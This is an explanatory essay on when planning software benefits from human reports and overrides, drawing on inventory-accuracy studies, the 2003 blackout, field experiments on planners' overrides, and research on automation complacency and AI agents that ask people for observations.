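A company with bad plans can buy a better optimiser or collect better information, and these fix different errors. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) separate these errors for a system in which several language models read local records and send short reports to a coordinating model, which makes the plan.

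Let $H$ stand for everything the coordinating model has at a given moment: the request, the shared background, the reports, and any records it has opened since. The same $H$ may fit several states of the world, and a plan that works in one may fail in another. Some risk of failure therefore remains however cleverly the model reasons. Ao and his co-authors write this remaining risk as

$$V(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \max_a \Pr(a \text{ is correct} \mid H)\right].$$

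For each possible set of reports, some answer $a$ is most likely to be correct. The chance that this answer is wrong is the unavoidable risk with those reports, and $V(H)$ is the average of that risk over all possible sets of reports. "There is no workable plan" also counts as an answer, and is correct when no workable plan exists.

Actual software may miss the best answer, which adds a risk $e(H)$ and makes the total risk of failure $V(H) + e(H)$. A stronger model, a longer search or a second review of the same reports can at best reduce $e(H)$ to zero. Reducing $V(H)$ requires a new report or another look at the records.

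The same distinction applies to costs. Suppose a workshop has to run one job a day on one of two machines. Machine 1 is free but is down on 10% of days, and choosing it on one of those days costs 1,000. Machine 2 always works and costs 300 per job.

| Rule | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| Always use machine 2 | $300$ |
| Always use machine 1 | $0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 100$ |
| Use machine 1 unless someone reports that it is down | $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 300 = 30$ |

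Software that always picked machine 2 would waste 200 a day by using its information badly, since the 10% figure alone shows that machine 1 is cheaper on average. A better optimiser would save that 200, but it could not get the cost below 100 a day, because without a report it has the same information every morning. Someone who goes to machine 1 and reports its status saves up to another 70 a day, which no improvement in the optimiser could save. The last 30 remains even with perfect reports, because on one day in ten the job has to run on the more expensive machine.

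The full 70 depends on accurate reports that arrive before the job starts. If the reports miss a share $m$ of the breakdowns and give a false alarm on a share $f$ of the good days, following them costs

$$30 + 70m + 270f$$

per day on average. Missing half of the breakdowns halves the value of the reports, to 35. False alarms do more damage because there are nine times as many good days. If more than about 26% of good days bring a false alarm, the workshop would do better to ignore the reports and always use machine 1, even if they never miss a breakdown.

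A report is also worth more when the decision is close. If machine 1 were down on 30% of days, either machine would cost 300 on average without a report, and a perfect report would cut the average cost to 90, saving 210. If it were down on 90% of days, the workshop would use machine 2 anyway, and the report would save only 30. Planners with time for only a few phone calls should therefore check the facts that could change the plan, which are not always the facts they are least sure about.

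Ao and his co-authors tested the distinction on eight small assignment problems. Each had four to eight appointments, too little regular capacity for all of them, and outside providers who might take some. Each report stated only whether one provider was available. A language model that planned directly from the reports solved five of the eight problems correctly. A fresh model then reviewed the plans using the same reports, and the score stayed at five. Another reviewer, which could also open the full records, got all eight right after reading an average of 2.25 more records per case.

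Eight problems are too few to show how often such reviews fail in practice. But the researchers also enumerated every state of the world that fitted the reports and found that each decision made from the reports alone was the best available, so poor reasoning did not cause the three failures. An approval meeting can fail in the same way if everyone in it relies on the same printout.

The content of a report matters as well as its accuracy. Suppose a service centre can handle eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the last. A specialist could report whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is free. Learning that the particular provider is free completes the plan at once. If the specialist reports only that some provider is free, a plan exists, but someone still has to look up whom to call. Ao and his co-authors prove that choosing reports to finish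 as many plans as possible immediately can make the remaining cases very expensive to finish, with no upper limit on the ratio as the problem grows. A dispatcher who asks only about one provider can face the same problem when that provider is unavailable.

Their model assumes that reports and records are accurate and that nothing changes during planning. Shops are a good place to test the first assumption because staff can count what is on the shelf and compare it with the record.

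### How often records are wrong

*Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 inventory records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% did not match the stock in the store. That figure includes records off by a single unit, which often wouldn't matter. The size of the errors is more worrying, because the average gap was five units per product, about 35% of the average quantity on the shelf, according to *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025).

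The causes are mostly mundane. An account of the research by the University of Chicago's Booth business school gives the example of a cashier who sells one lemon yogurt and one plain yogurt but scans the lemon one twice, which leaves both stock records wrong by one. A sales assistant may swap a shirt for another size without scanning either. Distribution centres send the wrong goods, and nobody checks the delivery. At another retailer in the same research, 16% of the items that customers asked staff to help them find were in the store but in the wrong place. Even an accurate stock record can then mislead the software about what customers can buy.

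When a stock record is too high, the error can perpetuate itself. Suppose the software reorders a product when its record falls to two. The record shows five, but theft has emptied the shelf. Nobody can buy the product, so the tills register no sales, the record stays at five and the software never reorders. Researchers call this inventory freezing. Forecasting software may also mistake the weeks without sales for a lack of demand, which may lead the retailer to drop a popular product. The tills are working correctly, but they only register sales, so someone has to look at the shelf to discover that it is empty.

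Rekik and colleagues studied about 24,000 products in eleven stores of a British grocery chain and again found errors in about 65% of the stock records. To test the effect of counting, they had one store counted a second time and compared its sales with those of a similar store that was not recounted. Over the next two months, the recounted store's sales were about 11% higher than the comparison predicted. DeHoratius and Raman had earlier estimated by simulation that frozen stock costs about 1% of sales, which they regarded as a lower bound.

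The 11% comes from a single pair of stores, so a local event at either one could explain part of it. Rekik and colleagues attribute the whole gain to products whose records had shown too much stock, as expected under the freezing explanation. But their published regression for this breakdown does not compare those products with their own earlier sales, so the result may partly reflect popular products' tendency to have overstated records. The counts probably helped, but 11% is a poor basis for another retailer's budget.

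Corrections can introduce errors too. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility where the procedures for correcting discrepancies caused about 80% of them. Staff at a grid operator had a similar experience in 2003, with much less time.

### The grid operator's software in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread across parts of the United States and Canada. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for overseeing the reliability of several utilities' networks, including that of FirstEnergy in Ohio. It used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from part of the grid with a model of which lines are in service to calculate the voltages and power flows everywhere else. A second program used the result to test whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or power station. Operators needed the results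 to decide what to do next, although neither program scheduled anything. Both programs depended on the correct status of each line.

MISO normally ran the estimator every five minutes. At about 12:15 its result disagreed badly with the measurements. A line in Indiana was out of service, but the model still showed it as working because MISO had not yet set up the automatic link for that line's status. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. The analyst had switched off the five-minute trigger to look for the problem, but forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

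Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and shut down at 14:02. A neighbouring organisation, PJM, supervised that area, and the line's status was not automatically linked to MISO's estimator either. At 15:09 an engineer told a MISO operator that this line seemed to be the problem. The operator wrongly replied that it was in service, and the engineer spent about twenty minutes trying to reach a solution on that basis, until the operator phoned PJM and learned that the line was out. Once the status was corrected, the estimator reached a solution, and the second program followed at 15:41. Both were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade across the grid.

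The engineer's twenty minutes of computation could not make up for a false line status that one phone call could correct. MISO had an advantage over the shops because its software received measured power flows that conflicted with the model. Staff could therefore see that something was wrong, though not which line was causing the problem. In the shops, a frozen product's record is consistent with its lack of sales, so no such conflict reveals the error.

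A working estimator might not have prevented the blackout. MISO still considered its programs under development, its operators had missed other alarms that afternoon, and FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarm system had failed. But the four-hour gap removed one chance to notice the danger. FirstEnergy lost three major lines between 15:05 and 15:41, and later simulations showed that after the first loss the system could no longer withstand certain further failures without dangerous overloads. MISO's programs could have warned of this about an hour before the cascade.

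FMLink's *Improved state estimator gives Midwest ISO comprehensive view of power grid* reports that MISO soon completed its estimator, which then drew on raw data from tens of thousands of points on the grid. More data did not end such failures elsewhere. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes in its *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* an estimator that failed to solve for 37 minutes. Nobody ever established why. This time the operators could still see the state of the grid, and the regional coordinator's own estimator kept running, so they did not depend on one program and one phone call.

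### People as sensors for AI agents

Staff at MISO chose whom to phone and what to ask. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own through other software, may send such requests itself. In March 2026 Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge, argued in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* that agents increasingly use people as sensors, verifiers and bearers of liability.

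An insurer's software agent can open a claim but cannot see the dented car, so it asks the driver for photographs. A diagnostic agent may ask a junior doctor to check a patient's legs for swelling. Bhatt calls the set of such requests a "Human API", after the interfaces programs use to call one another. People also verify an agent's work, as when it ranks job candidates and asks a manager to approve its top choice. If a rejected candidate sues for discrimination, the manager who approved the choice may be held responsible for a ranking that someone else's software produced.

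Bhatt's main objection is the loss of control. A clinician who signs off on a treatment plan exercises authority, but one whom the software merely prompts to check for a fever is "functioning as a thermometer", supplying feedback but no longer overseeing the software. Bhatt also expects the feedback to get worse as requests multiply, because overloaded people answer carelessly or approve everything. People who know an agent is monitoring them may also stop reporting inconvenient facts. The proposed remedies include a log of every request, a limit on requests per hour, and a rule that the agent's developer stays liable when a person confirms a decision.

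The essay gives examples but no figures for how common any of this is, though engineers are designing for it. *Human Tool* (2026) proposes describing each person to a language model as a tool it can call, with entries for the person's capabilities, information and authority. The information entry covers private and situational knowledge. The authority entry specifies which decisions need the person's approval, and this would preserve some of the oversight that Bhatt fears losing. *A2H* (2026) proposes a registry of "Human Cards", which list a person's role, expertise, contact details and current availability. An agent that needs a code review can search the registry for someone with that skill who is free. But expertise is a poor guide to who has private information, since the best person to ask about machine 1 may be whoever is standing beside it.

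Companies are also replacing many human reports with sensors and connected records. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) describes a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes as package volumes change. A manager walking the floor could not count packages that often. Another Amazon program automatically records when support staff check in at their stations, according to IT之家. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers still objected, saying the warehouse was too dynamic for the algorithm. More frequent counts address that objection only when the changes are in things Amazon counts.

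The factory that Perevalova and her co-authors studied is moving in the same direction. Its digital dashboard combines orders, attendance, qualifications and the condition of machines, and offers workers only the orders they can carry out. The researchers expect planners to spend less time coordinating details and more on exceptions, priorities and data quality, but they describe only a design and report no results from its use. The dashboard updates its data on machines and materials only once an hour, so if a machine fails just after an update, the software will treat it as available for almost an hour unless someone reports the failure.

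Retailers can now predict which stock records are wrong. Cardiff University (2026) reports on a model developed with more than 1.3 million stock-audit observations from six grocery retailers. It finds roughly 19% more errors than leading conventional methods. About nine in ten of the records it flags are wrong, but if these retailers' records were as bad as those in the British stores, about two in three records picked at random would be wrong too. The model also flags more than 80% of the cases in which the record shows stock but the shelf is empty, before they cause significant losses. This is more useful because these errors stop the software from reordering the product.

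Bhatt concedes that robots and wearable devices may close part of the gap, but asserts that the hardware won't keep up with what agents need to know. The essay offers no evidence for that, and the retail research suggests that software can at least reduce how often a person has to look. Rekik and colleagues note that radio tracking tags also reduce stock errors substantially, though they don't eliminate them. Sensors are less help with a customer's unspoken dislike of Ben, or an order that a buyer has mentioned only on the phone. Even in the Cardiff project, where the software now chooses the shelf, an employee still goes to count the stock, much as Bhatt describes.

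## Do planners' changes improve the plan?

A planner who changes a plan rarely learns whether the change was right, because nobody carries out the original. If the plumbing firm's dispatcher moves a shower job from Ben to Ana and Ana finishes on time, Ben might have finished sooner. Comparing changed plans with unchanged ones doesn't reliably show whether the changes help, because planners tend to change the plans that already look bad.

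The most informative field studies randomly choose the cases in which people's changes take effect and compare them with similar cases in which the software's decision is final. Two such experiments in the car-parts trade had opposite results.

### Two experiments with car parts

A US retailer of replacement car parts has to decide which products each store should keep. Its stock turns over only about once a year, and a customer whose car has broken down won't wait for an order. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes software the company built to flag underperforming products for removal from each store, using local car registrations, weather and sales histories. The company's buyers, known as merchants, rejected more than half of the software's choices and kept those products.

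Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested these overrides in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*. For each product, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the affected stores and the merchant in the rest. After twelve months, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The average was negative because the vast majority of products were mature or in decline, and the software did better on those.

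The researchers attribute the gain to merchants hearing about new parts from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealerships repair it and buy the parts from manufacturers such as Bosch, so the manufacturers see early demand before the retailer does. Interviews confirmed that merchants and suppliers discuss this demand constantly. But an override here usually meant keeping a product that the software would have dropped, so a blanket rule against dropping new products might have captured much of the same gain without any information from suppliers.

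*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), by the same two researchers and Dayton Steele, studied merchants at a spare-parts chain who could instead change the demand forecast that inventory software used. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average with their changes than when the software used its own forecast. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”* gives further details.

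| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The decision to remove a product from a store | The demand forecast for a product |
| Products | Flagged by the software as underperforming | 17,476 products, about 3% of them new |
| What chance decided | Which stores followed the merchant, for each product | Which products merchants could adjust |
| Average effect of merchants' changes on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |

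### Should planners adjust inputs and leave outputs alone?

Together, the two results suggest that planners should adjust the software's inputs but not its outputs. A plausible reason is that a merchant may know that a part is about to sell well without knowing how many each of several hundred stores should hold. If the merchant raises the forecast, the software can still calculate the quantity for every store. George Mason University's account of the first experiment proposed a similar division, in which merchants choose the products and the algorithm distributes them.

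The experiments don't establish the rule, though, because neither compared merchants who changed inputs with merchants who changed outputs for the same products. The 2020 merchants handled only products the software had flagged as poor sellers, and their typical mistake was to keep too much. The 2025 merchants worked on a much broader range, and their upward and downward changes almost cancelled out. The percentages also describe different sets of products, so the gap between them doesn't measure the advantage of adjusting inputs.

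The results of the two experiments were consistent for new products but not for established ones. In 2025 the merchants cut the average squared error of forecasts for new products by about 60%, and left it almost unchanged for established ones. This fits the explanation that merchants know something about new products, wherever in the process they enter that knowledge. Merchants lost money on established products in 2020, but in 2025 they raised profits on those with high margins. The change of method or the different selection of products may explain this difference.

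The value of a planner's input also depends on how the software uses it. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* compared several ways of combining human judgment with a forecasting algorithm, in a laboratory experiment and a field study. In one of the most accurate methods, the algorithm learned how much weight to give the person's judgment. This method was more accurate than both letting people adjust the algorithm's forecast and feeding their judgment into the model as another variable.

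### Forecasts that people made worse

A third experiment fits the rule less well, because people adjusted an input and sometimes more than doubled its error. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) worked with a multinational maker of consumer goods that forecasts demand from a large Chinese online retailer to guide production and distribution. The software produces the forecasts in six steps, including estimating each region's share of demand and balancing the company's own forecast against the retailer's.

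The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 products to three arrangements for fifty weeks. Software alone forecast 873 of the products. A team of fifteen experienced forecasters could intervene in the two main steps for another 746, and took part in all six steps for the remaining 269. The table gives the average error as a multiple of actual demand, so 0.50 means an error half as large as demand. "New" means launched less than six months earlier.

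| Products and forecast horizon | Software alone | People in two steps | People in all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

For established products, full involvement halved the error at thirteen weeks but did not help at two weeks, where limited involvement worked best. For new products, full involvement more than doubled the error at both horizons. Revilla and colleagues argue that people can recognise an unusual change when they have a long sales history to compare it with, but tend to see patterns that are not there when the history is short and noisy.

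So people did worst with new products here, but best with them in the car-parts trade. The most likely reason is that the car-parts merchants could ask someone who had already seen the early demand. The consumer-goods forecasters could consult marketing colleagues and company records, but these may have offered little that helped predict sales of a product launched last month. A product's newness is therefore a poor guide to whether a planner should intervene. A better guide is whether the planner has a source of information that the software lacks.

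The exact figures warrant some caution because the researchers analysed only the final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting trade. Only about a quarter of the products were new, so the results for full involvement with new products probably rest on about seventy items. The thirteen-week measure is also described ambiguously. It may be the ratio of forecast to demand, for which 1 would be perfect, in which case full involvement would still be best for established products and worst for new ones.

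### Blocking only the worst overrides

Although adjusting the software's inputs can do harm, planners can improve a plan by overriding its outputs, provided somebody can tell the good overrides from the bad. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, tried to distinguish them in its pricing. Its software forecasts demand for each product in each country at fifteen levels of discount, then picks a discount of up to 70%. Managers who specialise in a category such as men's outdoor sportswear can override the result. They may notice a trend before it appears in the data, but they can only lower a price further, and they set the same discount in every country.

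Other managers approve these overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall discount level suits the country and don't review individual overrides. Overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked managers' overrides of the software's prices by the company's forecast of their effect on the profit margin. Their first experiment covered the worse half of the ranking, nearly 33,000 products in twelve countries, and blocked the overrides in randomly chosen groups of products for fifteen days. The managers proposing the discounts didn't know. The second experiment lasted thirteen days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides in the chosen groups. The table shows how blocking affected the products that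 managers had tried to reprice.

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worse half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment, worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment, better half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Blocking every override did not increase profit, because it also removed the better half, which were valuable. The 237% figure is a poor guide to what a company could gain by blocking only the worse half, because one part of that sample was losing money under the managers' prices, which made the baseline small. The second experiment blocked a comparable half and found a gain of 11%, though that estimate is uncertain.

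Both trials were also short. Managers often discount a product because the company has too much of it, and two weeks may be too little time for the cost of unsold stock to appear. The experiments could therefore have made blocking look better than it was.

A forecast that lacked the managers' knowledge could still predict which of their overrides would work. To explain this, Huelden and colleagues point to the limits that Zalando places on its own software, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Managers can go beyond these limits. If the manager's price also does better in the forecast, the override probably corrects an overcautious rule. On this account, some good overrides involve no private information about fashion.

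### Why people depart from an instruction

Warehouse workers sometimes override software for reasons other than having better information. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, the study of Alibaba's packers, divides their departures from the software's instructions into two kinds. In an information deviation, the worker uses private information to find a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker dislikes the instruction, cannot carry it out exactly or chooses not to. For example, if a set of items fits a small box in only one arrangement, a packer in a hurry may use a larger box.

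A company can learn from an information deviation, but for a complexity deviation it needs to give an instruction that people will follow. The researchers wrote a new algorithm that predicts when a packer is likely to switch to a larger box and changes the instruction for that package in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages it targeted, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

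This experiment compared two algorithms, so it doesn't show what would happen if Alibaba forbade deviations. Packing time also doesn't include the extra cardboard and van space that larger boxes use. Still, the result matters for anyone who counts overrides, because the new algorithm reduced them without the workers learning anything or the company becoming stricter.

Sometimes people depart from a plan because the software optimizes for the wrong goal. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets of one chain. Store managers received order advice from software and consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. How much they moved depended on factors such as shelf space and the size of a delivery case relative to an item's sales. The researchers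 infer that the managers were accounting for the work of handling goods in the store and the sales gained by keeping shelves full, both of which the software left out.

That study was not randomised and did not measure how the managers' changes affected profit. Better evidence that their changes had merit comes from a rule the researchers based on the managers' habits. The rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same average stock.

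A talk abstract published by the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) describes similar behaviour but presents it as possible bias. Store managers with an automatic ordering system kept postponing recommended orders, rushed to order when the system recommended nothing, and inflated the quantities. However, a manager who orders on a Tuesday instead of a Friday might be trying to reduce the Friday staff's workload.

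### Testing whether people add information

A log of orders or overrides becomes more useful when someone compares it with what happened afterwards. Alur and colleagues devised a statistical test of this kind for predictions and applied it to medical triage. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted it to college advisers who use algorithmic warnings about struggling students. Let $X$ be everything the algorithm has on record, $A$ the action a person chose and $Y$ the outcome. If people relied only on the recorded data, their choices would reveal nothing more about the outcome once we know $X$:

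$$A \perp Y \mid X.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means that two quantities are statistically independent. If $A$ still helps predict $Y$ among cases with the same $X$, the person may have used information not in $X$.

The plumbing firm could apply the idea to forty boiler repairs that its software treats as identical, allowing two hours for each. Suppose the dispatcher extends ten of them to three hours. If those ten take 2.8 hours on average and the other thirty take two, the dispatcher apparently knew which repairs would be difficult.

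Another explanation is that Ana worked more slowly because she had three hours. An action can change the outcome as well as anticipate it, and Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot show that a person targeted an action expertly. Expert targeting requires that the action works, that it works better in some cases than in others, and that the person picks the right cases using information the algorithm lacks. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for expert targeting, so the researchers also read the advisers' notes to see what the advisers had known about each student.

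An experiment can separate the two explanations. The dispatcher marks the jobs they think need more time, and the firm extends a random half of them. If the marked jobs that were not extended overrun, the dispatcher had some knowledge of which jobs needed more time. Comparing the two halves shows whether the extension helped.

Forecasts allow a simpler check, because changing a forecast doesn't usually change demand directly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the software's error and $\eta$ the planner's adjustment, so that the new error is $\varepsilon + \eta$. Its variance, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, is

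$$\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta).$$

Every adjustment adds some scatter of its own, $\sigma_\eta^2$. It reduces the total only if it runs against the software's error strongly enough, which means

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2.$$

A planner with real information can still fail this condition by making too large a correction. Suppose the software's weekly forecast is always off by ten drums, too high as often as too low. A planner moves every forecast by ten drums and picks the right direction 70% of the time. The error is then zero in 70% of weeks and twenty drums in the rest, so the average squared error rises from 100 to 120. If the planner moved each forecast by only four drums, the average squared error would fall to 84.

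The merchants in the 2025 car-parts experiment passed easily. Their adjustments had a variance of about 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181, and it was −2,065. The adjustments reduced the variance of the forecast errors by about 1,768. Kesavan and colleagues point out that planners can also improve accuracy by correcting a constant bias, which takes no private information. For example, if the software always forecasts five too many, a planner who notices can subtract five. But the merchants' average adjustment was only 0.32, so correcting a constant bias explains very little of the gain.

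### When changes help

A planner with private information also needs a reason to use it well and the ability to do so. Kesavan and colleagues call these conditions motivation, opportunity and ability, and roughly measure them by a product's margin, its newness and the size of its supplier, respectively. The merchants' changes brought larger gains for high-margin products, new products and products from large suppliers.

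Margin is an imperfect measure of motivation, since a correct change is worth more on a profitable product, however little the merchant cares. But the merchants' changes also cut the average squared error of the forecasts for high-margin products by more than a quarter. For low-margin products the error rose, though the increase could be due to chance. The merchants may have taken more trouble where more money was at stake, or they may have known those products better.

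Incentives can also lead a planner away from the company's goal. The supermarket managers had to get deliveries onto the shelves, so they noticed a cost that the software left out. Managers whose bonuses depended only on full shelves would have reason to order too much, even if they were just as well informed.

The merchants were not selective enough about which forecasts they changed. Changes to the 10% of products with the highest margins produced about two-thirds of the net gain in profit. Changes to the top 30% produced slightly more than all of it, because changes to some low-margin products lost money. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of low-margin items and 82% of high-margin ones. The company would have earned at least as much if they had left most products alone, although a margin cut-off chosen after seeing the results will probably work less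 well next time.

The size of a change is another clue to whether it improves the plan. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2009 analysis by Fildes and colleagues of forecasts at four companies, where small adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and larger ones to improve it. Planners make big changes when they have just heard about a big order, whereas many small changes are probably tinkering. Planners would therefore do better to skip changes they can't give a reason for than to make their changes bigger.

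People also adjust forecasts in response to things other than their own information. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to an AI-based forecasting system. How well the algorithm performed strongly affected how people adjusted its forecasts, but the label "AI", which carries no information about future demand, changed how they interpreted that performance.

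The business studies measure outcomes such as profit, revenue, workload, packing time and forecast error, but none measures safety. An override that prevents a serious accident once in ten years would hardly affect average profit, and a two-week trial would almost certainly miss it. Purely commercial disasters can also be too rare to show up in these averages. *Believing in Analytics* describes pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny each, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. If a company abolished overrides because the average one loses money, its planners could no longer make the occasional override that prevents such an error.

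## How well do planners notice a bad plan?

A planner can stop a disastrous price or an unworkable schedule only after noticing it, and bad plans often look like good ones. Suppose the plumbing firm's dispatcher checks Tuesday's schedule and sees that Ana has the boiler job, neither plumber has two jobs at once, and the drain job starts at eleven. The software has already checked all of this. If the stock list shows two boiler valves but the shelf is empty, the schedule will fail even though it satisfies every written constraint, and the dispatcher can't tell from the screen.

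A schedule can also be valid but far worse than necessary. A planner can check it against a list of constraints in one pass, but confirming that no better schedule exists can take as much work as finding the best one. The plumbing firm has a shortcut because the late drain job rules out finishing before noon, but larger problems seldom have one. With four vehicles and 25 jobs, about the size of the problem that Prenzel and Ringwelski gave their students, there are $4^{25}$, or about a quadrillion, ways to assign the jobs to vehicles, even before deciding their order. A planner may have to build part of an alternative schedule to judge the software's, and so repeat some of the work it was meant to save.

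Planners rarely check everything, and often they shouldn't. A planner who skims the output of software that almost never goes wrong may be using the time well. Complacency means checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants, so accepting one bad plan doesn't prove that a planner is complacent.

### Can people check work they no longer do?

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, made the best-known argument that automation undermines its own overseers in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper describes designers who consider people unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave people to watch the automation and do whatever they could not automate. The people then lose practice. Manual skills fade without use, and knowledge of how a process behaves develops only when someone applies it and sees the result. The first overseers of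 a new system can draw on what they learned doing the job by hand, but their successors lack that experience. Overseers usually have to step in because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. The most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may therefore require the most training.

Bainbridge also doubts that people can check a computer's decisions at all. A company installs the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, faster and more precisely. Nobody can then verify in real time that it is following its rules, so the overseer can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to judge them.

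Parts of this argument depend on time pressure and do not apply to a planner who has several hours. Bainbridge cites research showing that people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, but a planner who reads tomorrow's schedule is not waiting for a rare signal. Control-room operators used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, and a planner can usually take that time too. *Scheduling and Rescheduling Operations Using Decision Support Systems* (2021) cites findings that people take longer to intervene when they use a decision aid, because they first have to regain their grasp of the situation. This delay matters much less the day before the work than in the middle of a breakdown. The planner can also telephone a plant or try another schedule, so a task that would otherwise be impossible only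 takes more time and effort.

Planners lose practice whether or not they are short of time, and Bainbridge extends the point to scheduling. Extra time does little to help a planner who no longer knows how long it takes to clean a machine between two products. How much practice planners lose depends on which tasks the software leaves them. The chemical company's planners often repaired schedules, which probably kept their knowledge fresh. If the software had made those repairs, they would have had far fewer occasions to learn. Planners also learn less from practice when they can't see how a rejected plan would have turned out. Bainbridge's evidence of fading skill comes from people who control machinery, so its extension to schedulers is plausible but less well supported.

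### Airline pilots and a poor route

In a flight-planning experiment, several experienced pilots chose a bad plan even though they had the weather data they needed to recognise that it was bad. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave thirty airline pilots four cases in which a flight already in the air might need a new route. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and spent about half of the three-hour session learning to use the planning software.

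All thirty pilots could see the same weather maps and sketch a route from one navigation point to the next, while the program calculated fuel and arrival times. Ten pilots had only this sketching tool. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within them. The remaining ten had both tools, and the program also showed them a suggested route as soon as the case began.

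The third case was a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with thunderstorms scattered along the way. The program treated the weather forecast as certain. Its automatic suggestion avoided all forecast turbulence and rain by passing to the east, between two severe storms that could easily grow and merge. This route satisfied the program's constraints but relied on a forecast that might be wrong. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain, the program proposed a more sensible route to the west.

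| Version of the software | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last column shows that most pilots who received the automatic suggestion did not accept it blindly. Several produced a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected the route for that reason alone. They then fell back on the eastern route without considering how the storms around it might develop. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

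The first case suggests why sketching helped. Pilots who drew their own route had to zoom in and choose the next leg at a point where one option passed close to a storm. This led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten chose a route farther from the storm. Of the twenty pilots who could get suggestions from the program, eighteen took its route, which passed closer to the storm, often after looking only at the national map. All of these routes were reasonable, so nobody made a serious mistake. But in the third case, the same habit of judging a finished route without zooming in was dangerous.

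The statistical evidence for a difference is much stronger in the first case than in the third. With only ten pilots in each group, a gap at least as large as the one between one pilot and four would appear about 30% of the time even if the software made no difference. The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* concludes from the results for both pilots and dispatchers that an early suggestion can change how people interpret the situation as well as how they rate the alternatives, and that a poor one can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

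People can also miss a flaw that contradicts their written instructions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested AI agents that plan everyday tasks and then carry them out, at levels ranging from full automation to full user control. In one task the agent chose an itinerary that conflicted with the requirements, and some participants didn't notice, even with full control. The researchers suggest that a convincing plan can mislead people into trusting its wrong steps. Unlike the pilots, these participants could have found the flaw without knowing about weather, by comparing the itinerary with the task.

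### Rejecting good plans

A planner can also distrust software too much and reject good plans, a tendency often called algorithm aversion. Workload may affect this tendency. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko on people who shared the job of assigning tasks with a computer. They were willing to let the computer make most assignments when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. If planners behave similarly, they will overrule the software more often when they have less time to check its plans.

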